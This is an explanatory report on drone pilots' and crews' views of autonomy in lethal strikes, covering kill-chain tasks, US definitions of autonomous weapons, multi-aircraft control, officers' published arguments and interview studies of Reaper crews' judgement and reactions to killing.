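# What drone pilots think of machine decision-making in lethal strikes

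## Which decisions a drone can take over from its crew

Armed drones are aircraft with no one on board that carry weapons or, in the smaller types, are themselves the weapon. Crews on the ground fly them, search with their cameras and decide what to attack. Software already does some of this work, and crews disagree about how much more they want to hand over. A strike is a series of separate tasks, and a machine can take over one without taking over the next, so a pilot's opinion of "autonomy" tells us little unless we know which task the pilot means.

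The first lethal missile strike from a drone took place in October 2001. Air forces call the steps in such a strike the kill chain, and the shortest version has three: find the target, fix its exact position and finish it. In the Second World War this could take weeks, according to the retired US Air Force general David Deptula in *Consolidating the Revolution* (2017). One aircraft took photographs, a base developed the film, analysts studied it and other aircraft later dropped the bombs. The Predator, the first armed drone in wide American use, carried both camera and missile, which cut the process to minutes.

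### One strike, step by step

The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, is a remotely piloted aircraft with a wingspan of 66 feet or more. Its two-person crew works in a ground station. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, and the sensor operator runs the cameras and the targeting laser. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using the view from its camera, usually into the target. Some FPV drones now have terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects an enemy radar's signal and attacks the source without a person choosing which radar to hit.

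| Step | Reaper | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Weapon that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off | Autopilot under the crew's eye, or a local crew by hand | Pilot | People launch it |
| Navigate | Pilot, with autopilot | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software, within limits people set |
| Search | Sensor operator and video analysts | Pilot, often with help from another drone's crew | Software |
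| Detect | Crew and analysts | Pilot, sometimes prompted by software | Software |
| Identify | Crew, analysts, ground controller | Pilot, sometimes with recognition software | Software, by matching a stored target type |
| Judge legality and civilian risk | Commander, ground controller and crew, at times with a lawyer | Pilot and commander | People, before launch, for a type of target and an area |
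| Approve | Commander or ground controller | Pilot or commander | No separate step: activation covers it |
| Release | Pilot | Pilot locks the target and hands over the steering | Software |
| Guide | Sensor operator with a laser, or the bomb itself to set coordinates | Software | Software |
| Assess | Crew, through the same cameras | Usually another drone's crew | Other people or sensors, if any are watching |

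For years, a Reaper needed a second crew for take-off and landing. A Reaper pilot in the United States flies by satellite, with a delay of about two seconds between command and response, which is too long for landing by hand. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, one crew near the runway usually launches and recovers the aircraft, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission. Air Combat Command reported that in July 2021 a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used an automatic system to launch a Reaper from Creech, 55.6 miles away. Kristal Munguia writes in *SLR* (2023), an Air Force article on the change, that aircrew still supervise the autopilot and can step in at once. She adds that most Reaper aircrew had never launched or landed the aircraft, so for them the autopilot took over a task that other crews had done.

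Detection, which means noticing that something is there, is easy to confuse with identification, which means establishing what or who it is. Software can compare the outline of a tank with thousands of stored images. A man on a motorcycle is harder to identify because his outline is the same whether he is a fighter or a farmer, and a Reaper crew may watch someone like him for days before anyone reaches a conclusion. There is therefore little reason to expect recognition software that does well on vehicles to do well on people.

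The legal judgement depends partly on identification, but someone must also decide whether the law of war permits an attack on this person or object, and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Deptula notes that lawyers sometimes join the decision in Reaper strikes. When friendly troops are nearby, a central part is played by a ground controller, a soldier who directs air strikes from the ground and is known in US usage as a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC). The NATO manual *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) reserves this work for certified personnel. It distinguishes them from forward observers, who may call for and adjust supporting fire but are not qualified to control an air attack.

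Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes three types of control, which differ in how closely the ground controller supervises an attack. In Type 1 the controller must see both the aircraft and the target. In Type 2 the controller needs to see only one of them, and in both types the controller clears an attack with the words "cleared hot". In Type 3 the controller needs to see neither, and a "cleared to engage" call can cover repeated attacks, for example on a convoy well away from friendly forces. A Reaper pilot who fires on such a call is already acting on the approval of another person, who often cannot see what the pilot sees.

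How much control a person has over a weapon after release depends on how it is guided. A laser-guided missile flies to the spot that the sensor operator marks, so the operator can redirect it by moving the spot. With terminal guidance, the pilot's role can end once the software locks on to the target. Software could recognise a target in combat from an average of one kilometre away, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. If the radio link fails over that kilometre, the drone can still reach the target, but the pilot can no longer call it off.

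With a weapon like the Harpy, people decide in advance that it is lawful to attack any radar of a certain type within a set area and period. The weapon then targets whichever of these radars switches on. Nobody assesses that particular radar or what is next to it at that moment.

### Autonomy and the human loop

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a named function without human input. A drone may be autonomous only when landing. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower. The most widely used definition, from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

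Under this definition, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if it can search for, track and rank targets, time its shot and steer itself to the target, provided that a person keeps control over which targets it engages. An FPV drone with terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous. So are some "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch, where the operator has to aim and time the shot so that nothing else is likely to be in the seeker's view. The directive does not cover laser-guided munitions that the operator steers by hand.

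A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one at a time, the definition does not settle whether the operator's selection still holds.

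Most public argument instead describes a human as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch and stop an attack but need not approve it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or supervises the attack. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human supervisor is therefore still an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

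The same aircraft can move between these categories without new hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the drone finds a possible target and the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. A pilot's opinion of the Altius would thus depend on which rules the pilot had in mind.

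The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't specify how much thinking the person does. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera video, with people validating the results. That averages one every fifty seconds, day and night, divided among however many people are on duty. The software has taken over only searching, detecting and part of identifying, but this has also changed the job of approving what it finds. The same piece contrasts Avengers with Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Its targets are machines, and too many arrive too fast for a person to approve each one.

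### Several proposals under one name

"More autonomy" can mean an autopilot that lands the aircraft, software that sorts video, a drone that finishes its own dive or a weapon that picks whom to kill. In 2017, Deptula listed landing, control of several aircraft at once, collision avoidance and analysis of surveillance data as functions to automate. He did not list target choice or the decision to fire. A pilot could consistently want everything on that list and oppose autonomous weapons, because target-selection software endangers anyone who resembles a target, while the risk from landing software is to an aircraft.

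The proposals affect one another, though. The 2026 version of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* entry states that a single operator can control up to three Reapers. Multi-aircraft control is a proposal about flying and staffing, but an operator with three aircraft has less attention for each camera and may come to rely on software to select which picture to look at. A pilot who objects to multi-aircraft control may therefore be worried about identification rather than flying.

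### Confidence, trust and reliance

Much of the research on pilots and machines is about trust, which has several meanings in ordinary speech. Trust is the willingness to rely on a machine when something is at stake, whereas confidence is the belief that the machine can do a task. A pilot who has watched recognition software pick out the right vehicles through a month of trials has good reason for confidence, but may still refuse to use the software when friendly soldiers are 200 metres from the target. A pilot who refused would answer yes to a survey question about whether the software works and no to one about whether they would use it that day.

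Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the machine. It usually follows from trust, but it can occur without it. An FPV pilot whose picture breaks up near the ground may let the software finish the attack only because the alternative is losing the drone. Pilots can also be ordered to rely on the machine, or forbidden to even if they trust it completely. How often crews use a function is therefore weak evidence of what they think of it.

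Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is. If a recognition program misidentified one vehicle in fifty on a clear day and one in five in fog, a pilot with calibrated trust would rely on it in clear weather and check it closely in fog. Pilots who trust the program too much will miss some of its errors, while those who trust it too little may make mistakes it might have prevented. Calibration is difficult in war because a program's reliability changes. CSIS found that recognition models needed constant updates with new data as the enemy changed its camouflage and decoys, so a pilot who found a model reliable in March could be wrong to trust it as much in May.

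### Who counts as a drone pilot

The US Air Force avoids the word "drone" for its large aircraft. Deptula objects that in military speech a drone is a flying target, and that the word wrongly suggests remotely piloted aircraft act independently. His complaint is partly justified, since "drone pilot" now covers people whose work has little in common.

A Reaper pilot is a commissioned officer with long flight training, and the sensor operator is an enlisted airman, sometimes not long out of school. They may work at a base in Nevada, on eight-hour shifts that often run over, and then drive home. Their aircraft come under enemy fire, but the crews are not on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts at least seven Reapers lost in 2025 to the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, and about a dozen over Iran. The crews' strain comes from long watching, rotating shifts and having to keep the camera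 on the scene after a strike, close enough to see the bodies.

In Ukraine, an FPV pilot may be a volunteer or a conscript, working from a cellar or dugout within reach of Russian drones that hunt for pilots. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief, and the wounded can wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. The drone rarely returns, so the pilot flies one attack after another instead of watching one place for days. Autonomous functions also let more people do the job. CSIS reported that soldiers could learn to operate drones with these functions in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying had required many hours of practice.

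How useful a function is depends on these differences. Automatic landing means the Air Force doesn't have to send launch crews and their equipment abroad, but it doesn't help a drone that explodes on arrival. Terminal guidance can keep an FPV drone on target despite jamming, but a Reaper has less need for it because its sensor operator already marks the target with a laser. Ground controllers fly neither aircraft, but they are closest to where the weapon lands, and a machine that misidentifies a target could kill them or the soldiers beside them.

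## What American drone crews have said in public about autonomy

In July 2015 about a thousand artificial intelligence researchers, along with the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, signed an open letter urging armed forces to stop developing autonomous weapons. The same week, the American defence news site Defense One published *US Drone Pilots Are As Skeptical of Autonomy As Are Stephen Hawking*, which drew on interviews from that June with "several drone pilots". It quoted at length one pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, whom the military identified only as Capt. Kristi.

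### Capt. Kristi's reasons

Her first concern was faults. If something went wrong with her aircraft, she wanted to know "that there's an input I can fix", rather than sit wondering where the coding had gone wrong. She also complained that the Air Force taught its crews to be aviators and then sat them at a computer. She was objecting to automation that gives the pilot no way to step in. She would probably accept the landing autopilot that Reaper crews now use, since the crew can take over at once, but not terminal guidance that continues after the radio link has failed.

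When asked about autonomy in general, she asked whether the reporter meant signals intelligence (intercepted radio and telephone traffic), images or strikes. Her words support the reading that her answer depended on the function, which is narrower than the wish for "big restrictions" that Defense One inferred. She was definite about strikes. "If it's going to be a strike that my name is on," she said, she wanted to know about it and would give it all her attention. Software that picked out a target and then requested her approval could let her know about the strike, but she would not have given it all her attention if she had been watching another aircraft until the request came.

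The headline claims much more than this. Defense One did not report how many pilots it spoke to or how many were sceptical. The military made Kristi available, and we don't know whether her views had anything to do with the choice. The Air Force was paying for research into more autonomous drones at the time, so it had little reason to put forward a sceptic. That is some evidence that she spoke for herself, but not that her colleagues agreed with her. The comparison with Hawking is also loose, as Defense One partly conceded. The signatories feared a global arms race in cheap autonomous weapons, while Kristi was talking about her own aircraft and strikes.

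### One pilot, several aircraft

The drone force was short of people in 2015. That March, General Larry Spencer, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, told a Senate panel that only about 30 percent of the drone pilots in an internal survey planned to stay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looming RPA Operator Crisis*. One proposed remedy was multi-aircraft control, which puts one pilot in charge of several drones. Air Force researchers were working on a control station that would let a single crew run up to seven. A Creech pilot who heard "more autonomy" that summer therefore had good reason to think of dividing her attention among more drones.

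The idea was already several years old. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009 to 2047* promised a leaner force built on increasingly automated aircraft, and Mathewson (2009), who presented the plan, showed a slide of the potential savings. The slide's unit was the round-the-clock patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night and so takes several shifts of pilots.

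| Arrangement | Date on the slide | Pilots for 50 patrols | Pilots per patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft per pilot | 2011 | 570 | 11.4 |
| Two patrols per ground station | 2012 | 250 | 5 |
| The same, with half the patrols automated | None set | 150 | 3 |

Defense One described this as autonomy cutting the number of pilots from 570 to 150, but the slide shows two separate changes. Giving each ground station two patrols, plus an aircraft on its way to or from one, would save 320 pilots. Automating half the patrols would save another 100, with 25 pilots left to monitor them. Most of the saving would therefore come from pilots dividing their attention, and the rest from aircraft that could run a patrol by themselves.

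U.S. Air Force slides from the same briefing compare drones to harbour cranes. A conventional port has four operators per crane, while an automated port has one operator for six cranes. The comparison fits strikes poorly because a target, unlike a container, can move on its own.

*Now, the Predator Four-Ship*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that test flights had shown one pilot could control four Predators at once. The pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled. The system worked as long as no more than one aircraft needed active piloting. Each Predator still had its own sensor operator, so the system reduced only the number of pilots needed.

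Colonel Jim Cluff, who commanded the drone wing at Creech, told Defense One that the multi-aircraft control (MAC) project had failed because he still had to keep pilots available. An aircraft that circled for eight hours needed only monitoring, but it could need its own pilot at any time to follow a target or fire. "We didn't gain any savings with MAC," he said. Ben Newell, a spokesman for Air Combat Command, did not want a crew switching between two scenes, especially when one was turning into a strike.

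This problem grows quickly as each aircraft needs more attention. Suppose a pilot has four aircraft and each needs full attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none of them needs it at a given moment is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 29 percent. Two or more therefore need the pilot at once about 5 percent of the time, or an hour and a quarter a day. If each aircraft needs full attention 30 percent of the time, this rises to about 35 percent, or more than eight hours a day.

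Cluff gave no such percentages, and on these assumptions his claim that nothing was saved looks too strong. Twelve pilots with four aircraft each would cover 48 aircraft. Even at 30 percent, they would need only about five more pilots on average to handle the overlaps. A shared reserve of a dozen would nearly always be enough, for a total of 24 pilots on shift instead of 48.

But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because four aircraft watching the same raid will all need their pilots at the same moment, and so will four aircraft in the same storm. A commander who can't abandon any of those missions has to staff for the worst hour, which brings the number back towards one pilot per aircraft. A reserve pilot who takes over in the middle of an attack also won't have seen the hours of surveillance that led up to it.

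Robotics researchers use a rule of thumb called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can manage. It is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its work suffers, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct it. A surveillance drone that can circle for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of work has a fan-out of 15/5 + 1, or 4. If the same drone is following a car through a town, it may need attention after one minute. Its fan-out is then 1/5 + 1, or 1.2, so in practice the operator can manage one aircraft.

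Switching between screens makes this worse. If the pilot in the first case takes two extra minutes to recall what was happening, interaction time rises to seven minutes and the fan-out drops to about three. The formula also assumes that a drone can be left alone until the pilot is free, which is often false during a strike, though true of a surveillance orbit. A better autopilot lengthens the neglect time for flying, but it helps much less with identification, where the pilot spends most of the time looking and judging. A pilot in a hurry may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

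Senior officers still promoted greater autonomy. Colonel Brandon Baker, the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, said that having pilots physically fly Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he wanted to put the pilot "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small and largely autonomous drones, with a human still deciding on airstrikes. Under the definitions in the previous section, that pilot would still be in the loop for lethal strikes.

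In December 2023 a single crew from Air Force Special Operations Command controlled three Reapers at once in New Mexico, using new government-owned software, according to European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI assists AFSOC with A2E* (2024). The crew, the usual pilot and sensor operator, managed the three aircraft for about 30 minutes, according to SOFX's *AFSOC Advances with Three MQ-9 Reapers Controlled by Single Crew*. A spokeswoman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crew was to take over the aircraft from an ordinary ground station and work the controls and cameras as on a typical surveillance mission. They moved the aircraft's orbits and made a climb and a descent. The exercise did not test what happens when two of the aircraft need a pilot at the same time, which was Cluff's difficulty.

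By 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine listed control of three aircraft at once as an existing capability, but the listing doesn't show that crews use it on armed patrols. Special operations planners want to go further, and Army Recognition's *US Special Forces to Modify MQ-9 Reaper to Launch Drone Swarms* describes five planned interfaces that would let one operator or crew direct several drones, including small ones launched from a Reaper.

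### A Reaper pilot's case for autonomy

Drone pilots have also argued in print. Some Reaper pilots did so in 2018, in response to a survey of ground controllers. Captain Michael Byrnes had flown more than 2,000 hours in Predators and Reapers and had been a Reaper instructor at Creech, Kristi's base. In *Nightfall* (Byrnes, 2014), he argued that machines would inevitably outfly human fighter pilots, and that the Air Force would put its own forces at risk if it rejected such machines for emotional reasons. His position was almost the opposite of the one in Defense One's headline.

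Byrnes built the argument on the work of the fighter pilot John Boyd, who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that gets through the loop faster and more accurately tends to win. Byrnes treated every step as information processing. He wrote that a machine can make millions of corrections in the 200 to 300 milliseconds a person takes to react to a simple stimulus.

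He then imagined FQ-X, an uncrewed aircraft that could turn more sharply than a pilot could withstand. It would close to gun range, pick out a weak point on its target, such as the engine's compressor, and hit it with cannon fire. Two rounds would cost about $20, compared with roughly $300,000 for a missile. If the enemy shot one of these aircraft down, the others would learn from its last moments.

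There was little evidence for this in 2014. In 2008, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had flown F-15s got software to learn basic fighter manoeuvres in a flight-test laboratory. Byrnes himself rated the technology at level three of nine on the Pentagon's readiness scale.

He also confined his claim to combat between aircraft. He explained in a note that the sky is a nearly empty background, whereas the ground is cluttered and attacks there depend heavily on context. Kristi was talking about ground strikes, so the two pilots do not contradict each other. *Nightfall* is therefore not evidence that Reaper pilots want software to choose targets on the ground.

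Byrnes also did not want to take people out of the decision to kill. He suggested dividing an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and setting the operator's role in each phase separately. Alternatively, the machine could fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but would need an operator's consent before taking a human life. He likened such rules to the three types of control used by ground controllers, which already give pilots different amounts of freedom.

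The consent rule makes FQ-X's advantage smaller than Byrnes suggests, though. FQ-X is supposed to win by acting within milliseconds and by cutting its data link so that the enemy can't detect it. To get consent, it would have to transmit and wait for a person in every fight against a crewed fighter. Byrnes accepted that risk where moral questions outweigh it.

Byrnes was less confident about responsibility. He thought that the operator and the chain of command answer for what the machine does when it works as intended, but that blame is much harder to assign if it kills someone the operator never meant to harm. His example involved human pilots. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, and nobody went to prison. He concluded that the Air Force had to plan who would take responsibility for autonomous weapons, or it would have no better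 answer than it had then.

Major Michael Kreuzer raised several objections in *Examining Future Of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles And Remotely Piloted Aircraft*. He pointed out that since the 1940s people had kept predicting that true artificial intelligence was about a generation away. He thought the MIT software merely applied calculations to specific scenarios and lacked the learning ability that Byrnes's aircraft would need. He also doubted that such aircraft would be cheap, expecting savings "in the range of percentages rather than orders of magnitude".

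His legal objection was that somebody must be accountable for a killing, and a machine without self-awareness cannot be. Kreuzer noted that even critics of "killer robots" tolerated automatic defences such as the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. He thought the same logic could extend to combat between aircraft as long as people controlled the network. The two officers disagreed less than it may seem, mainly about how soon the software would be good enough and how closely people would have to supervise it.

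### Crews who wrote their own software

For *Dark Horizon*, Byrnes (2015) surveyed 114 Predator and Reaper pilots and sensor operators in February and March 2015, a few months before Defense One's interviews. The Air Force had about 1,200 drone pilots at the time. The survey was about career satisfaction, so it doesn't show how many of them distrusted autonomy, but one result fits what Kristi said. Respondents rated their aircraft an average of 6.4 out of ten and their ground stations only 4.4, so some of her unease may have come from working with bad controls.

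The article also describes crews who wanted more automation and built it themselves. Captain Brandon Magnuson found his squadron using spreadsheets to time its holding patterns before an attack. He wrote a program that used data from the aircraft to show the pilot when to turn towards the target. Byrnes thought a logical next step was to let the software steer the aircraft through the holding pattern.

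Another Reaper pilot, Captain Curt Wilson, drew up a plan to end the rule of one pilot per aircraft. Byrnes imagined that some pilots could then be on call and that one pilot could fly two Reapers. Keeping pilots on call partly answers Cluff, since they could do other work until needed, but it would fail whenever an attack developed faster than a pilot could get to the controls.

According to Byrnes, some leaders feared that with such software the job would no longer be flying, and others asked who would maintain a program written by one pilot. He describes pilots pressing automation on reluctant commanders, whereas Defense One described the Pentagon pressing it on reluctant pilots. Byrnes was not neutral, since he believed that an Air Force run by fighter pilots undervalued drone crews, and he chose the examples. But Magnuson's program took over timing and might later have taken over steering,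 and neither task involves deciding whom to attack, so Kristi could have welcomed the program without changing her mind about strikes.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Eleven years after *Nightfall*, Byrnes, by then a lieutenant colonel commanding a support squadron at Creech, co-wrote an article with a very different message. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues) attacks the Air Force's plans for collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets built to fly with crewed fighters under software control. The four officers write as test pilots with experience of drones and stealth fighters. They favour research into autonomy but want the Air Force to buy only enough of the new jets for experiments until the software has been shown to work against realistic opposition.

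By then, software had done some of what Byrnes predicted. In a 2020 trial organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. Browne and colleagues point out that the program knew its opponent's exact position, speed and direction throughout, and the pilot did not. In 2024 the Air Force announced that nobody had touched the controls of its X-62 test jet during an entire flight. The four officers found that the software had run only in set parts of the test flights, and the Air Force corrected its press release.

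They give three reasons not to rely on autonomy soon. Software often fails to interpret its sensor data correctly, even on ordinary roads. It has too little training data, because air combat is rare and no peacetime exercise can show what an enemy will do with unfamiliar equipment. It is also easy to deceive. In one experiment, changes too small for a person to notice made recognition software misclassify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 percent of the time.

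The first of these is hard to reconcile with *Nightfall*, in which Byrnes set ground attack aside in 2014 because air-to-air combat seemed much simpler. The 2025 article describes cockpit displays that show friends as enemies, and aircraft where there are none. According to the article, an experienced pilot can recognise that the picture is unreliable and look for more information.

*Ready, Fire, Aim* does not cite *Nightfall*, so readers have to work out how far Byrnes has changed his mind. The two articles are partly compatible, because in 2014 he allowed that the technology might take 30 years, and the later article is about what to buy now. But it calls the three problems inherent limits rather than temporary obstacles, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that machines would do every step better. The laboratory results it relies on may soon be outdated as recognition software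 improves. The shortage of wartime data will probably last longer, since better software doesn't provide it.

Browne and colleagues also criticise the Air Force's fallback, which is to have a pilot in a nearby fighter supervise the uncrewed jets. In 2024 the service's civilian head said that a jet that lost contact would fly home by default. Browne and colleagues reply that the pilot would have to supervise unreliable machines during the most demanding part of the job, and that an enemy could remove several aircraft from the fight by shooting down one. The first objection is close to what Cluff said about Reapers ten years earlier, except that the fighter pilot would also be in danger.

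Crews at Creech gave up manual take-offs and landings on 22 May 2025, when the 11th Attack Squadron flew its last sorties over the radio link needed for them. Crews lined up for a final turn on the runway, according to Creech Air Force Base's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*. One crew member said that everyone had known the shutdown "was inevitable". The remark may express acceptance or only resignation, but either way it concerns landing, which Kristi would have kept separate from strikes.

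Commanders have been more worried about the number of aircraft they are losing. "We are going through them at a rate that is concerning to us," Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi said of the Reaper in 2026. DefenseScoop reported that the loss of dozens of Reapers in Operation Epic Fury had led officials to look for a cheaper successor they could buy in large numbers. If the Air Force buys many more drones without training pilots in proportion, each pilot will have more of them to watch, and the Air Force will need a better answer to Cluff than it had in 2015.

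## Interview studies with drone crews and fighter pilots

Three researchers have between them interviewed about 200 American and British drone crew members and support staff. They asked mainly how crews judge a target and how killing from a distance affects them, so their work describes the human part of a strike that software might replace. It contains very little about what crews think of autonomy. Another study asked pilots about autonomous machines, but it had only 14 participants.

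### What a crew adds to an order

In March 2019 Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force pilot who also works on the ethics of war, interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff at two American bases. In *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* he argues that a crew thousands of miles from a target can exercise judgement as if it were much closer. The distance that matters, in his view, is between the battlefield and the point at which someone can apply judgement to what is happening there. He calls this "phronetic distance", after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

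Chapa explains the idea with two American attempts to kill Osama bin Laden. In 1998 a navy ship fired cruise missiles at a site in Afghanistan about 500 miles away. Bin Laden had decided during his journey to go to Kabul instead, and nobody could redirect the missiles or even knew that they should. In the 2011 raid on his house in Pakistan, a pilot saw the first helicopter come down hard and chose a different place to land. Officials in Washington lost contact with the troops for more than 20 minutes, but the troops kept making their own decisions.

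A Reaper crew is much farther away than the ship was, but its members can watch the target and change their minds. By Chapa's measure, an FPV pilot in a nearby cellar may be more distant than a Reaper crew in Nevada if, in the last stretch of an attack, terminal guidance has taken over and the radio link has failed.

Most of Chapa's evidence is stories about strikes that crews stopped or delayed. One pilot, Captain Andy, described a firefight in which the two sides were about 75 metres apart. The ground controller, confused and under fire, sent the crew an attack briefing that gave his own troops' position as the target. The sensor operator felt that something was wrong, so the crew checked and told the controller about the error. "You're not going to get that with a robot," Andy said. He expected a machine to shoot at whatever coordinates it received.

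He is right about a machine that only follows coordinates. But a fairly simple program could compare a target's coordinates with the known positions of friendly troops, and it might catch this mistake sooner than a tired sensor operator. It would need accurate position reports, which are hard to get from soldiers in a firefight. The crew could also notice that the briefing didn't fit what they had been watching. That would be harder to do with software, which would have to work out who was fighting whom.

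Lieutenant Clifton, a Reaper pilot and former sensor operator, recalled three occasions when he told a ground controller he was uncomfortable with a strike. Each time, the controller held off. Clifton thought all three strikes would have been legal, so software that checked only the legal conditions would have allowed them. Its designers could require more certainty than the law does, but they would have to decide which missing details should stop an attack. Clifton did not say who the people on his screen turned out to be, so we can't tell whether holding off was the right decision.

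Master Sergeant Sean, who trained sensor operators, had delayed several strikes because he was worried about civilians. The crew waited and then hit the target on open ground without harming any civilians. Software could help by counting the people near a target and estimating when the target will reach an empty stretch of road. But the target may escape or attack someone during the wait, and no measurement can determine how much of that risk to accept.

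Captain Shaun's example comes from the MC-12, a crewed surveillance aircraft. Analysts and ground staff watching his video from Afghanistan reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert under a road and began to prepare an attack by another aircraft. Shaun's crew had doubts and repeatedly held up the process. The pair then walked up to two adults, and the difference in size showed that the pair were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water flow.

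Software might have estimated the children's height from the video before the adults appeared. Chapa treats the case as a success for human judgement, but the report of a bomb also came from people. The case is better evidence that a second group should have the power to question the first than that people judge better than machines. A crew could question a program's choices in the same way, provided it had as much time to look as Shaun's crew did.

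The machine would also need the authority to refuse an attack. Shaun found it easier to stop an attack from a Reaper than from the MC-12, because in the Reaper he was responsible for the weapon as well as the camera. A pilot in the loop would keep that power, but a pilot on the loop would have to notice the problem and intervene before the machine fired. Shaun's crew might not have done that in time, because they had only a feeling that something was wrong.

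Some philosophers had expected remote crews to be more obedient than other soldiers, since crews in no danger have less reason to act before they receive orders. Chapa's cases count against this as a general rule. They don't show how often crews refuse, and Chapa wrote in a note that he wanted first-hand perspectives and was not drawing qualitative or quantitative conclusions. He recorded a little over eight hours of audio, an average of about 15 minutes per person. Most but not all of his interviewees said that commanders would support a pilot who held back, and crews without that support might hold back less often.

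### Refusals and reactions to killing

Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons for his dissertation, *From a Distance* (Campo, 2015). All of them had killed people with a Predator or Reaper. He asked about their emotions, relations with other people and thinking after a strike, and compared the answers by background, technology and type of mission.

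About 74 percent of the crew members had an emotional reaction to their first strike, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported after Campo presented the results. This includes positive and negative reactions, and more than a fifth of the crew members had both to the same event. The overall rate was similar regardless of previous job or combat deployment, but negative reactions were more common among sensor operators, people who had joined the drone force directly and those with no earlier combat deployment.

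Campo found that crews who had followed a target for a long time before killing him reacted much like crews who had not, and that high-definition video made no difference either. Crews reacted most strongly after missions in which friendly troops were in danger or the strike harmed, or nearly harmed, people or property it was not meant to hit. If this is right, software that took over the long search for a target would not necessarily make killing easier on the crew.

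A strong reaction also doesn't show what someone wants from software. One sensor operator who is distressed by killing might be glad to let a machine guide the missile, while another might find it intolerable that a machine had killed someone in their name. Campo's 74 percent could include many people of both kinds, so the figure doesn't measure opposition to autonomous weapons.

Twenty-two of the 111 people Campo interviewed described stopping or delaying a strike because something about the target or its surroundings did not feel right, according to Chapa, who compares these accounts with his own. All 22 believed that following directions without question would almost certainly have caused unintended harm. They may have been right, but Campo had no evidence for this beyond their own accounts.

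About one in five of the 111 crew members therefore had such a story, but the share of strikes with an intervention depends on how many strikes each person took part in. If they had taken part in ten each, 22 interventions would amount to one for every 50 strikes, and if two each, one for every ten. The accounts also omit any cases in which a crew had doubts, fired anyway and later learned that the doubts were justified.

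Campo also found that about 4 percent, or four or five people, had opted out of a strike because they wanted to avoid killing. Half of them tried to hide this from their commanders, yet they told Campo, himself a senior officer, which suggests that his interviewees spoke fairly openly. The finding also complicates the argument for human judgement, because a commander may be unable to tell a sensor operator who doubts the target from one who can't bring himself to kill. In both cases the crew does not fire. A machine would remove both kinds of refusal, so an air force that wanted to eliminate the second would also lose the first.

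### The British Reaper crews

Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics and former Royal Air Force chaplain, spent longer with his subjects. He described his methods to the psychology writer Annie Brookman-Byrne in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020). He began with a questionnaire, and 25 people wrote 40,000 words in reply. In the summer of 2016 he spent several weeks with British squadrons in Nevada and England, sitting behind crews as they flew. On his second day he watched two strikes that killed seven people. He eventually interviewed 45 serving and 21 former crew members, as well as 24 of their spouses and partners.

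The partners' reactions provided a check on what crew members said about themselves. Only a handful of crew members claimed that the work had not affected them, and in two cases their spouses laughed at the claim. Lee otherwise found no typical response. Some people had done the job for five years or more and seemed content, while others were close to burnout after one or two. A sensor operator he calls Jake could not carry out another strike after his first blew off part of a Taliban fighter's leg.

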